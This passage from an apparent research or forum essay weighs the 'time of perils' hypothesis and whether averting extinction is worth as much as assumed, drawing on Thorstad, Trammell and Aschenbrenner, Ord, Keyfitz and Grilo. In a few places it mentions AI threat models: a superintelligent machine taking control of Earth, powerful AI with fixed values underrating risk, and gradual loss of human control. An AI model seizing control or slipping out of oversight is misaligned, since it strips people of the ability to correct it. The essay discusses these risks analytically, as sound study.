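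Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but has three objections. First, most people who think the risk is high are worried about engineered pandemics and AI, which come from advances in technology rather than from consumption. Second, safety research can create dangers of its own. A system for deflecting asteroids could also direct one towards Earth, and Ord thinks developing such systems would be a bad idea. Third, societies may not divide their resources well, because each country would rather let others pay for safety and elections reward quick results.

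Shulman made a point similar to the third, objecting that the model treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision by the whole world. A commenter quotes him in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the model. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique written with advice from Trammell, dismisses some common objections but finds others strong enough that the 2020 paper should not change people's views much.

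The 2024 model answers the first objection by making technology itself the source of danger. Let A be the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, whether by paying for protection or by banning risky production. Consumption is then C = A × x, and the hazard is

δ = k × Aᵃ × xᵇ

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that b is greater than a, so when technology improves, people can become safer by holding consumption steady and devoting all the gains to safety. If b were not greater than a, only an endless fall in consumption could prevent extinction. Another constant, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than one, and several economic studies support a value in that range.

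In their simulation, the dangerous period begins in 1949. People at first make no sacrifices for safety, because consumption is too valuable to them. The hazard is now about 0.1% per year, peaks at just under 0.2% around the middle of this century and then falls indefinitely. Ignoring natural disasters, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on.

However, the hazard falls slowly. With the paper's values (a = 1, b = 2 and γ = 1.5), it is eventually proportional to 1/A^0.2, so for it to fall tenfold, people have to be able to produce 100,000 times as much. If technology improves by 2% a year, the hazard drops by about a third each century and takes about eighteen centuries after the peak to reach 0.01% per century. (These figures, like the others in this part, follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in it.) More effective precautions would speed this up, but as long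 as γ is 1.5, a tenfold fall in the hazard always requires more than a hundredfold increase in what people can produce. This is much slower than the sudden drop Thorstad describes. Humanity still has a good chance of surviving in the simulation because the hazard starts fairly low and keeps falling.

In the model, later danger also depends on why danger is high now. If technology in one world is ten times as dangerous as in another at every level of precaution, people there take much stricter precautions, and their long-run hazard is only about 1.6 times as high. If two worlds have the same technology but people in one place a tenth as much value on survival when they decide on precautions, their long-run hazard is about 6.3 times as high. So a rescued world is likely to become nearly as safe as others if its technology caused the danger, but to remain much more dangerous if the cause was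 that people cared too little about the risk.

Poor coordination has a similar effect. If twenty equal countries each ignore the benefits of their precautions to the other nineteen, each bears the full cost of its own restraint for a twentieth of the benefit. With the simulation's other values unchanged, people start taking precautions about a century later, the hazard peaks at about 1.6% per year, and the chance of surviving from now on drops from 65% to about 2%. A factor of twenty therefore matters a great deal in this model, although Thorstad thought it was too small to matter much. This makes the assumption of good policy the weakest part of the economic argument.

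### Settling other planets

Sagan thought every civilisation had to travel into space to survive, and Elon Musk gives survival as a reason for wanting to settle Mars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that humanity can't survive in the long term without settling space, since a disaster on one planet may not affect the others.

Thorstad replies that settling space mainly protects against natural disasters, which cause very little of the risk. Ord puts natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000 and total risk at one in six, so removing all natural risk would lower the total from 16.67% to 16.66%. Ord's figure for climate change, another danger that settlement might reduce, is only one in 1,000. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that had already taken control of Earth. Distances between stars might protect people, because even a threat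 moving at the speed of light would take years to arrive. But settling other star systems will take many millennia. He adds that some writers expect settlement to raise the risk, for instance by leading to military conflict.

A commenter on Thorstad's forum post thinks he underrates settlements within the solar system. People on Mars would live behind airlocks, monitor their environment closely and have warning of a pandemic on Earth. If the number of settlements doubled each century, there would be about ten in three or four centuries. The commenter thinks any catastrophe not aimed at all of them would then have almost no chance of killing everyone. Thorstad responded that the worst scenarios involve deliberate attacks, such as a virus that infects everyone before anyone notices it. People carrying that virus could also travel to Mars.

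Space settlement could make a world safe even if it had been very dangerous before. Distant settlements would protect a society that had nearly destroyed itself in a war on Earth as much as a peaceful one, provided that it lasted long enough to build them. But at a risk of 20% per century, a world saved today has only about an even chance of surviving another three centuries. Settlements also wouldn't protect it from dangers that can spread between planets.

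### Running out of inventions

Thorstad's challenge relies on technology continuing to advance, but there may eventually be no new technologies left to draw from Bostrom's urn. One participant in the forum exchange about histories of risk gives some credence to this, and to the idea that few important technologies remain to be discovered.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish "transition risk", which comes from developing new technologies, from "state risk", which comes from having them. An experiment that might go disastrously wrong is a transition risk, while a stock of nuclear weapons is a state risk. Once there were no new technologies left to develop, transition risk would end, but state risk would stay at whatever level it had reached. If that level were above zero and never fell, humanity would be certain to die out eventually.

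The end of discovery could also weaken the economic argument, which relies on people becoming ever richer. In the simulation, if technology stops improving once people can produce a thousand times as much as they could at the hazard's peak, the hazard stays at about 0.04% per year. Humanity can then expect to last only about 27 more centuries.

Shulman is more hopeful about advanced technology. In the 2022 comment in which he thought civilisation more likely than not to reach a robust state, he predicted that cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would protect people from biological attacks. He also expected that countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter, and that local production would make supply chains short enough to regrow after a disaster. If he is right, state risk would also become very low, because defence would be much stronger than attack.

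Risk may be high now because attackers get new tools a few decades before defenders do. In that case, averting a catastrophe gives defenders time to catch up and make the world safe. But biology may favour attackers permanently, if building a new pathogen is always easier than stopping one. That would make the world dangerous both now and after the last discovery. Shulman's list describes how defenders could catch up, but it does little to rule out a permanent advantage for attackers.

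### Could AI end the danger?

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage existential risks, a possibility Bostrom discussed in 2014. Thorstad thinks this argument raises too many questions about AI to settle within the paper. He has said on the forum that the case for reducing existential risk may turn out to depend heavily on views about AI, which makes it important to get those views right.

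Supporters of the argument usually start from what AI systems could do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that safe AI systems could automate many measures for preventing other catastrophes. Shulman adds that AI systems which reliably serve human interests would block threats from those that don't, and could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable arrangement of this kind. A commenter on Thorstad's post thinks that people organised in new ways might achieve similar stability without AI, but that nobody yet knows how, and that the argument from AI is considerably stronger than the others.

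Another commenter argues that the danger from AI is temporary by nature. If the first superhuman AI system doesn't wipe out humanity, any hostile system built later will face an opponent that is at least as capable and has a head start. This would answer Thorstad's challenge, because the technology that causes the danger would also end it. The argument assumes that the first system stays ahead and that people can still rely on it, and neither is guaranteed.

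Thorstad's own work on AI gives him reason to be cautious. In a separate paper, he examines the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating pace until they far surpass people, and notes that a panel of researchers had sharply criticized it. If progress is slower than the hypothesis predicts, AI could still reduce other risks, but we would have less reason to expect one system to end the danger within decades.

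*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds on Aschenbrenner's work and accepts that people who see the risk growing will spend more on safety. It adds that the values of powerful AI systems might become fixed before anyone realises that growth in consumption is raising the risk. The systems might then keep underestimating the risk, and the safety spending might never happen. The paper also considers a gradual loss of human control, which might happen without a single alarming event for people to react to. On this view, AI could make the danger permanent by preventing the response that would have ended it.

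People also disagree about what would happen without advanced AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the alternative as waiting for an asteroid to hit. At the natural risk cited above, that wait would last more than 870,000 years on average. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of extinction or steep decline within a century at over 50% if nobody builds advanced AI. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, defends a ban on frontier AI development. It argues that humanity need not choose between accepting the risks of AI and fading out on a single planet, because it could reach an equally bright future by other routes. Critics of a lasting ban fear that the global government needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

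Some people conclude that AI should advance faster. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, draws on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work to suggest that faster progress may be safer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that, in the original model, faster growth raises the risk in each year, but humanity spends fewer years in danger before it is rich enough to spend heavily on safety. In the 2024 simulation, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high.

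These results are about technology in general, so they may not apply to AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a schedule that faster growth can't speed up. In that example, humanity may survive forever if dangerous technology advances slowly enough, but speeding it up can make extinction certain. Anyone who wants to speed up AI on these grounds has to show that protection against AI would speed up too.

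Even if AI can end the danger, saved worlds may be less likely to reach lasting safety than worlds that would have survived anyway. Suppose we think AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is easy, the risk of extinction is 5%, and survivors have an 80% chance of using AI to reach lasting safety. If it is hard, the risk is 45% and the chance of lasting safety is 20%. Worlds that would have survived anyway then have about a 58% chance of reaching lasting safety, but worlds saved by a proportional cut in risk have only a 26% chance, because AI is hard to control in nine tenths of them. Even so, a 26% chance of a very long future is worth far more than the few centuries a saved world could expect if the danger never ended.

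### What evidence would tell lasting danger from temporary danger?

We can't learn much about whether risk will stay high from humanity's safe past or from a narrow escape, since we should expect both whether the danger is lasting or temporary. Tracking a single danger over time would be more useful. If the yearly chance of nuclear war falls as states gain experience with the weapons, that suggests people can learn to live with a dangerous technology. If it stays the same for generations while those states grow richer and better informed, the arguments that wisdom and wealth will lower risk both look weaker.

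We could also track whether defenses catch up after each new threat appears. For example, when pathogens become easier to engineer, do detection and vaccines improve enough to make people as safe as before, and how much does that cost? If defenses repeatedly catch up, the danger may come mostly from the delay before they do. If they fall further behind each time, later technology will probably make things worse, as Thorstad's challenge suggests. How often new threats appear also matters, because people can't fully recover from one if the next always arrives first.

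Spending gives weaker evidence. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and much of the spending aimed at smaller disasters. They also note that three centuries ago people apparently spent nothing on preventing man-made extinction, since almost nobody had thought of it. Their model predicts that the share of resources spent on safety will keep rising with income. But a rising share would show only that people are willing to pay for safety, and each country could still be paying mainly for its own. It would be stronger evidence if countries accepted burdensome limits on their own dangerous technology when most of the benefit went to people elsewhere.

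## Does it matter which catastrophe is averted?

A narrow escape is bad news about a world's later prospects only if the cause of the danger persists. A comet on course for Earth would kill everyone whether the world was peaceful or violent, so people who deflected one would learn almost nothing about how long their civilisation will last. After a narrowly averted nuclear war, however, the hostility behind it is probably still there.

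An escape can be strong evidence of danger without changing how long we should expect the world to last. Suppose we had given 1% credence to the comet's existence. Learning that we had to be saved from it raises that credence to 100%. Yet our expected future stays the same, because once the comet is gone, a world that had one should last as long as a world that never did. The covariance between the risk removed and the value of surviving is zero because the value of surviving is the same in both types of world, however much the risk differs.

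### Asteroids and wars

Trammell illustrated the point with human psychology. Violence may keep declining until people are permanently at peace, or some anger and impulsiveness may always remain and keep causing world wars. An asteroid would be as likely to destroy one kind of world as the other, but work against nuclear war, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's, would disproportionately save worlds whose people are prone to violence.

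Suppose we give equal credence to a peaceful world, where the risk of extinction through war is 0.1% in every century, and a violent one, where it is 10%. An asteroid might also strike early this century, with the same probability in both, and there are no other dangers. The table gives the mean future of the worlds saved from each catastrophe, measured in peaceful centuries. (The arithmetic here and in the later examples does not come from a published source, except where a source is named.)

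| | Saved from the asteroid | Saved from war by a proportional cut |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the violent type | 50% | 99% |
| Mean future if all centuries are equally good | 505 | 19.8 |
| If a violent century is half as good as a peaceful one | 502.5 | 14.9 |
| If a violent century is as bad as a peaceful one is good | 495 | 0 |

The values in the first row depend only on how long a world lasts. Reducing asteroid risk by a percentage point is worth about 25 times as much as reducing war risk by the same amount, because violent worlds soon have another war. This holds even if life in a violent world is no worse.

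Trammell was more concerned with the quality of the future. In his extreme case, a violent future would be so bad that it would be better for a war to end it. In the last row of the table, averting a war is worth nothing, and if violent centuries were any worse than that row assumes, averting it would do harm. A longer future may also be a worse one, since a cruel but orderly world might outlast a free and quarrelsome one.

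Whether a catastrophe is evidence about people depends on what caused it. Ord fears that deflection systems could allow someone to steer an asteroid towards Earth deliberately, which would be as much evidence of violence as a war. An engineered pandemic that began with a laboratory accident would be evidence of carelessness, but a natural pandemic would be much weaker evidence about human behaviour.

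Reducing the risk of war can still be worth more than preventing an asteroid impact. If the asteroid has a one in 100,000 chance of causing extinction this century, removing all of that risk would be worth 0.005 of a century. Cutting the risk of war by a tenth would be worth 0.1 of a century, twenty times as much, because it would save far more worlds, even though their futures would be much shorter.

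*A critique of The Precipice*, a forum post about Ord's 2020 book, uses the same figure for asteroids and a one in six chance that AI causes extinction. From the ratio of these probabilities, it concludes that eliminating the AI risk would be at least 17,000 times as valuable as eliminating the asteroid risk. That ratio is right only if the worlds saved from each danger have equally valuable futures. If worlds saved from AI had futures 25 times shorter, as worlds saved from war do in the example, the ratio would drop to less than 700. The correction would have to be much larger to make eliminating the asteroid risk more valuable.

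### Living with a danger or passing through it

The distinction between state risks and transition risks helps identify which causes persist. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the distinction appears to originate in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates for as long as the condition behind it lasts. For example, if nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The size of a transition risk, also called a step risk, generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes.

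Suppose the risk of catastrophe this century is 10%. A saved world would last ten centuries on average if this is a state risk that stays at 10% per century, but a thousand if the risk comes from a single transition and falls to 0.1% per century afterwards.

Surviving a state risk or a transition gives people evidence about how dangerous it was. That evidence remains useful for a state risk, because the same risk returns in the next century, but it matters after a transition only if similar ones lie ahead.

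A state risk can be permanent and still leave a saved world with a long future. The natural extinction risk cited earlier was below about 0.01% per century, so a world that faced nothing else could expect to last more than ten thousand centuries. A rescue from an asteroid wouldn't change our estimate of that risk much, since we already have a long record of impacts and of species that survived them. We have no such record for nuclear war or engineered pandemics, so a rescue from one of these should change our estimate of its risk much more.

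According to an EA Forum post, natural risks are typically state risks, while some man-made risks, perhaps most clearly AI, are plausibly transition risks. Since man-made risks make up most of the total, the post concludes that most existential risk comes from transitions. That would be encouraging, because most saved worlds would then be past the danger.

The inference is shaky, though. Nuclear weapons are man-made, but the chance that someone uses them accumulates for as long as they exist. A transition can also end in a dangerous state. Powerful AI will still exist after a world survives its arrival, and if the arrangements for controlling it leave a risk of 1% per century, the survivors can expect a hundred centuries instead of a thousand. And if humanity makes a new transition every century, each with a 10% risk, its prospects are the same as under a permanent state risk of 10% per century.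 So even if we know that a danger is a transition, we can't tell how long the survivors will last without knowing how many transitions remain and what state they lead to.

### One danger after another

Suppose humanity faces a 5% risk of extinction, then a separate 30% risk, and if it survives both, reaches complete safety worth V. We ignore the value of the time before safety. Humanity's chance of surviving both risks is 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%.

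Removing one percentage point of the first risk raises this chance to 0.96 × 0.70 = 67.2%, a gain of 0.007V, or 0.70V per unit of probability removed. Removing one point of the second risk raises it to 0.95 × 0.71 = 67.45%, a gain of 0.0095V, or 0.95V per unit. Removing a point of the second risk is worth more because a world that survives the first danger still faces a 30% risk, while a world that survives the second is safe.

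But a world saved from the first danger is still worth 70% of V. As with the great filters discussed earlier, a single later danger reduces the value only in proportion to its own risk, so a rescue can be worth a lot even if the next danger is greater. The saved future has little expected value only if there are many later dangers or one that never ends.

These effects can be surprisingly large when the risks are very high. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, consider two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

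Elga and his co-authors also tested whether people see this. In their first experiment, 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three projects, each of which would reduce the risk of a different disaster. They knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that risk. Participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. They responded reasonably well to how much each project could achieve, but gave too little to projects addressing the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. They did the same when the instructions were rewritten to emphasise the chances of survival.

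Ignoring the effect makes little difference when the risks are lower. With separate risks of 10% and 1%, cutting the larger by one percentage point is worth only 10% more than cutting the smaller by the same amount. Ord notes in *The Precipice* that the effect matters little when all the risks are close to zero.

How to divide a budget between the two dangers depends mostly on how much it costs to reduce each one. Elga and colleagues assume that each dollar spent on a given risk removes the same number of percentage points. If a point also costs the same for both dangers in the sequence, all the money should go to the 30% risk until it is down to 5%. Ord instead proposes a Principle of Proportionality, quoted in *A critique of The Precipice*. It says that if the risks are equally tractable, or we have no idea which is more tractable, the world should fund work on each in proportion to its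 contribution to the total. If a risk's contribution is the amount by which the total would fall without it, the two contributions are 3.5 and 28.5 percentage points, so the first danger would get about a ninth of the money. The forum post's criticism is that Ord gives tractability hardly any attention. The criticism is fair, since a difference in cost could easily outweigh the difference between 0.70V and 0.95V.

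### When dangers have the same cause

So far, the two dangers in the sequence have been independent. Ord discusses what happens if they are not, using a 10% risk and a 20% risk. If the 10% catastrophe would happen only in cases where the 20% one would too, the total risk is 20%. If the two are independent, it is 28%, and if they never coincide, it is 30%. He expects most risks to be somewhat positively correlated, because a world war could worsen several at once and good institutions could reduce several. He considers this mildly good news because it lowers the total risk.

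Averting just one of the catastrophes does less good if they tend to strike the same worlds. Eliminating the 10% risk lowers the total risk by eight percentage points if the two are independent. If the first catastrophe would happen only where the second would too, eliminating it doesn't lower the total at all, because the second would still end every world saved from the first.

To see the effect of a partial overlap, suppose that both dangers in the sequence come from human violence. We give equal credence to a peaceful world, where the risks are 1% and then 5%, and a violent one, where they are 9% and then 55%. The averages are still 5% and 30%. The chance of surviving both dangers rises slightly, from 66.5% to 67.5%, which is Ord's good news. But if a proportional cut in the first risk saves a world, that world has a 90% chance of being violent, and so only a 50% chance of surviving the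 second danger. The rescue is worth 0.50V instead of 0.70V. If the first danger had been an asteroid with a 5% risk in either type of world, the rescue would still have been worth 0.70V.

With only one danger to follow, the common cause therefore makes a modest difference. As in the earlier example of competent and incompetent worlds, the difference grows if the same cause raises the risk of many later dangers. Suppose that ten dangers follow the first, each with a 5% risk in the peaceful world and a 55% risk in the violent one. A world saved from an asteroid then has about a 30% chance of reaching safety, compared with about 6% for a world saved from the violent danger. Adding more dangers can't raise this ratio above five, because almost all the worlds that survive them are peaceful, and peaceful worlds make up 50% of those saved from the asteroid and 10% of those saved from the violent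 danger.

*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, another forum post, criticises *The Precipice* and much related work for treating risks as nearly independent. If they are, it makes sense to ask which is the biggest and to divide efforts to reduce them into separate causes such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The criticism is a little hard on Ord, who does discuss correlation. But we can't work out how much averting a catastrophe is worth from separate estimates of each risk, because the value also depends on how often the same worlds face several of them.

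It may also be better to work on the common cause. In the last example with two dangers, eliminating the first one would raise the chance of reaching safety from 67.5% to 70%. Making the violent world peaceful would raise it to 94%. That is presumably much harder, but it would be worth about ten times as much.

### What happens to people whose lives are saved

Demographers have data on a similar problem, because a person saved from one disease will eventually die of something else. In *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, Keyfitz (1977) asked how much longer people would live if nobody died of cancer. A cure would have prevented about 350,000 deaths in the United States in its first year and lowered the death rate by nearly 18%. It might seem that the benefit would continue at that level, but since everyone eventually dies, it might also seem that a cure would only give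 people the chance to die of heart disease. Keyfitz named this puzzle the Taeuber paradox, after the demographer Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it.

How much is gained depends on how soon the people saved would die of something else. At 1964 death rates, eliminating cancer would have added 2.265 years, or about 3%, to the life expectancy of American men. Eliminating tuberculosis and deaths in childbirth had added many more years per person saved, because the victims were usually young. The remaining causes of death are concentrated in old age.

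Keyfitz measured this crowding with a number called H. If l(a) is the probability of surviving to age a, then

H = −∫ l(a) ln l(a) da / ∫ l(a) da

Cutting death rates by 1% at every age raises life expectancy by about H%. H would be 1 if the death rate were the same at all ages, and 0 if everyone died at exactly 75, because anyone saved from one cause at 75 would immediately die of another. For American men in 1964, H was about 0.2.

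Vaupel and Yashin (1986) show in *Targeting Lifesaving* that H is also the proportion by which life expectancy would rise if everyone's life were saved exactly once. For Swedish men in 1982, H was 0.15 and life expectancy was 72 years, so averting a man's first death would have given him about 11 more years on average. A civilisation with a constant risk of extinction has an H of 1, so averting its first extinction would double its expected lifespan.

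The Taeuber paradox therefore combines two effects. One clearly applies to civilisations, but the other, ageing, may not. If American men had faced a constant death rate, permanently removing 18% of it would have lengthened their lives by about 22%, instead of the 3% that Keyfitz found for cancer. Most of the difference arises because people's death rates rise steeply with age. Nobody knows whether the risk to a civilisation also rises with age, because we have only one to observe. The time of perils hypothesis implies that the risk will fall, in which case saving humanity now would be more like saving an infant than curing an old man of cancer.

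The second effect is frailty. Keyfitz assumed that causes of death are independent, but thought that people saved from cancer would probably be more susceptible to heart disease and other illnesses, so he regarded his figures as upper limits. If cancer and heart disease were just manifestations of ageing, curing one might make little difference, and it would be better to work on ageing itself. Violence plays the role of ageing in the sequence of dangers.

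Vaupel and Yashin give a formula for when the people saved have different prospects from everyone else. They multiply the number of deaths averted at each age by the remaining life expectancy of the people saved at that age, then add up the results. This has the same form as averaging dV over types of world.

*Targeting Lifesaving* illustrates how large the second effect might be with a population in which half the people smoke at the age of 35 and smokers have twice the death rate of non-smokers at every age. The smokers can expect 34.2 more years and the non-smokers 40.8, for an average of 37.5. Smokers also account for two thirds of the deaths at 35, so if we averted deaths at that age at random, the people saved could expect 36.4 more years, about 3% less than average. The effect is larger if there are two types of world, one with a 10% risk in every century and the other with 20%, and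 we have equal credence in each. The risk again differs by a factor of two, but the worlds saved by a proportional cut have expected futures about 11% shorter than the average of 7.5 centuries.

The correction is smaller for people because ageing limits how long even the healthiest can live, so doubling the death rate removes only about a sixth of a person's remaining years. In a world with constant risk, doubling the risk halves the expected future. Risk may also vary far more between types of world than between smokers and non-smokers. In the asteroid and war example, it varied by a factor of 100, and the worlds saved from war had futures about 96% shorter than those saved from the asteroid.

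People may also need saving more than once. *Repeated Resuscitation* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1987) models how many times someone can expect to have their life saved as death rates fall, using American death rates for 1900 and 1980 and a projection for 2050. Likewise, a violent world with a 10% risk of catastrophe in every century would need saving about once every ten centuries, or about a hundred times to last a thousand centuries.

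## Which worlds do real efforts save, and how much longer do they last?

Most of the examples so far have used a proportional cut, which removes the most risk from the riskiest worlds. Real efforts may work differently. For example, a good quarantine service could save a world that faces one deadly outbreak but do almost nothing for a world that faces fifty. Each type of world counts towards the saved-world mean in proportion to d, the amount of risk that the effort removes there, so we need to know how d varies with the level of risk.

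### Close calls and lost causes

Suppose a monitoring system stops one in ten attempts to release a pathogen, and any attempt that gets through kills everyone. Attempts come at random. If the risk of extinction this century would otherwise be 20%, the system lowers it by about 1.8 percentage points, which is nearly a tenth of the risk. If the risk would otherwise be 99%, the system lowers it by only 0.6 points. A world that dangerous can expect between four and five attempts, and stopping one of them usually leaves another. (The arithmetic in this part is not from a published source unless the text names one.)

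We can model such efforts simply by assuming that they shift the odds of survival. If the risk of extinction is r, lowering the odds of extinction by a small fraction g reduces that risk by about g × r(1 − r). The reduction is small when r is near 0, because there is little risk to remove, and when r is near 1, because a nearly doomed world is hard to save. It is largest when the risk is 50%, just as a campaign is more likely to change the result of a close election than of a landslide.

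The table shows how many percentage points of risk three kinds of effort remove. The fixed cut cannot exceed r. The last row covers the earlier example, with equal credence in a constant risk of either 20% or 0.1%.

| Risk this century | Risk cut by a tenth | Risk cut by one point, or to zero | Odds of extinction cut by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
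| 50% | 5 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Saved-world mean in the two-type example | 10 centuries | 95 centuries | 11 centuries |

Surviving worlds in that example last 557 centuries on average, so all three kinds of effort save worlds with much shorter futures than average. Shifting the odds gives nearly the same result as a proportional cut because neither type of world is close to doomed. The fixed cut saves worlds that last longer, but the safe type has only a tenth of a percentage point of risk to remove, so the usual product is still about six times too high.

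The choice between these assumptions matters far more to a pessimist. In the earlier case of 90% credence in a 99% risk this century and 10% credence in a 10% risk, a rescue by a proportional cut lowered credence in the safer type to about 1%. A rescue by an effort that cuts the odds of catastrophe by a tenth raises it to about 48%, because such an effort does so little in the nearly doomed type. The pessimist can then hope for a better world after a rescue, but a rescue is much less likely, because the effort removes only 0.19 percentage points of risk on average, compared with nine points for the proportional cut.

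### Do dangerous worlds neglect safety or resist it?

A given budget may remove a larger fraction of the risk in some types of world than in others. A world could be dangerous because nobody has taken cheap precautions, in which case a little money would remove much of the risk. Or it could be dangerous because governments and companies are racing each other and will fight any attempt to slow them down.

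In the two-type example, suppose an effort removes 10% of the risk in the safe type. If the dangerous type is merely negligent, the same effort might remove 30% of its risk. Compared with removing 10% in both types, this lowers the saved-world mean from 10 centuries to about 7, because more of the saved worlds are dangerous, but it doubles the value of the effort from 0.1v to 0.2v. If the dangerous type resists and the effort removes only 1% of its risk, the saved-world mean rises to about 52 centuries, but the value falls to 0.055v. A long expected future for saved worlds is therefore a poor guide to choosing an effort, because it can mean that the effort fails where people need it most.

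How long a danger stays neglected depends on whether people notice it. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion among philosophers and forum users, MacAskill pointed out that the US government values a statistical life at around $10 million. At that rate, he calculated, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them. He doesn't expect them to spend that much, but he does expect spending to rise as the signs of danger become clearer. Tremlett and another participant doubted the calculation because officials use the figure to choose between modest safety measures, and it may mean little when everyone's life is at stake.

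If MacAskill is right at least about the direction, obvious dangers will attract money without our help, and extra effort will do the most good in worlds where the danger is high but hard to see. People who overlooked one danger may well overlook the next, so these worlds could be both the easiest to save and among the most likely to need saving again.

### How long does the protection last?

An effort that lowers later risk as well also improves the prospects of every world that survives until then, and most of those worlds would have survived that long without the effort. If the risk is 20% per century and an effort cuts it to 18% for two centuries, then 82 out of 100 worlds reach the second century, and 80 of those would have reached it anyway. The first century's protection is worth 0.1v and the second century's is worth 0.082v.

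When we are unsure of the risk, lasting protection also changes which worlds get saved. In the two-type example, a small, lasting proportional cut in risk at first saves almost only dangerous worlds. But dangerous worlds die out, and from about the twenty-fifth century onwards, more than half of the worlds it saves are safe ones. A world saved then has an expected future of about 500 centuries instead of 10. So the argument about saved worlds applies most strongly to short-lived efforts, and would apply much less to an institution that lasted thousands of years.

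Few people claim to know how to do that. Rethink Priorities gives two examples of how widely persistence might vary: a law restricting computing power for AI, which the next government may repeal after five years, and a shield in space that protects Earth from asteroids for thousands of years. It says that in its model with constant risk and constant value, longer persistence can raise the value of an effort by up to 30 times. The multiple depends on the starting duration, and going from its one-year cut in risk to its 2,000-year cut multiplies the value by more than 400.

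At the same report's annual risk of 0.22%, humanity has an 80% chance of lasting a century, so the hundred-and-first year of protection is worth about 80% as much as the first. Diminishing returns become severe only over many centuries. The report says that an extra year of protection is much more valuable when added to one year than to a hundred, but this is true only as a proportion of the total.

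Rethink Priorities hypothesizes that the effects of efforts to reduce risk rarely last more than 50 years, but supports this with a general argument rather than measurements. An effort may reduce risk a lot or for a long time, but few do both. One commenter proposed settlements on other planets and AI systems that reliably protect people as exceptions. Muñoz Morán agreed that either could reduce risk for a very long time, but replied that no single project is likely to bring them much closer. That seems right for most projects, although contributing slightly to a permanent reduction in risk could still be worth more than achieving a large temporary one.

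The 50-year figure also leaves out a difference between types of world. Muñoz Morán asks how to count an action that someone else would have taken a few years later. Presumably we can take credit only for the years before they would have acted. In a careful world someone else would act soon, so our effort makes a difference only briefly, but in a negligent world perhaps nobody else would act for a century. Our effort may therefore make a difference for longest in negligent worlds, which are also the least likely to last.

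Preventing extinction has one advantage over other ways of influencing the distant future. Forethought discusses the claim that the effects of all other actions fade over time, and replies that values and institutions might become fixed this century, which would let the effects of other efforts last too. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen observed that extinction is permanent, but survival is stable only if humanity gets through a time of perils. MacAskill thought values or institutions were quite a bit more likely to become fixed this century than humanity was to die out, while Mogensen's gut feeling was that extinction was at least as likely.

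Mogensen's point is that the effects of preventing extinction can wash out like those of anything else, because the difference between a saved world and a dead one lasts only as long as the saved world does. At a risk of 20% per century, there is about an 11% chance that any of that difference remains after ten centuries.

Later generations might keep the saved world going themselves. Sittler reports Ord's suggestion that if reducing extinction risk is clearly worthwhile, people may eventually become convinced of this and do it systematically, whatever we do now. Sittler thinks this strengthens the case for acting this century, since it gives survivors a longer future. But this applies to the worlds we save only if people there also become convinced, and people in a world that needed saving have so far been slow to be convinced.

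### Does preventing extinction only postpone it?

Vasco Grilo raises a more radical doubt in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (2024). He starts from a calculation he used to accept. The median of the estimates he collected implies that a dollar can reduce existential risk by about 2 × 10⁻¹³. If the expected future contains 1.4 × 10⁵² lives, each dollar saves about 3 × 10³⁹ of them.

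Grilo objects that cutting the probability of extinction need not raise the probability of an enormous future by the same amount. In his distribution from 1 to 10⁴⁰ lives, described earlier, an effort to prevent extinction takes probability away from the low end. He expects nearly all of it to move to futures that are only slightly better, such as one where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049, and almost none to reach the high end.

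Grilo thinks moving probability between futures takes more effort the more their values differ, just as moving a heavy object takes more effort the further it has to go. He also gives the example of a pen that disappears from your desk while you are out for ten minutes. Light could travel 180 million kilometres in that time, but the pen is probably still in your home. In a later comment, he imagines 101 possible futures, numbered from 0 to 100, where future i is worth 10ⁱ − 1 and future 0 is extinction in 2025. If an effort shifts all of future 0's probability to future 1, the gain can't exceed 9, even though future 100 is worth almost 10¹⁰⁰.

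Grilo also illustrates the idea with a formula in which the change in probability decays exponentially with the value of the future, v, so the gain at each value is proportional to v × e⁻ᵛ. At 1.4 × 10⁵² lives, this is effectively zero. But because he measures v in lives, the scale of the decay is a single life. The formula would make even a future of a thousand lives almost unreachable, though a world that has just avoided extinction may have eight billion people in it. If the scale were a trillion lives, or 10⁴⁰, the decay would start at correspondingly larger values. Choosing the scale amounts to choosing how large a future the saved worlds have, which is what is in dispute.

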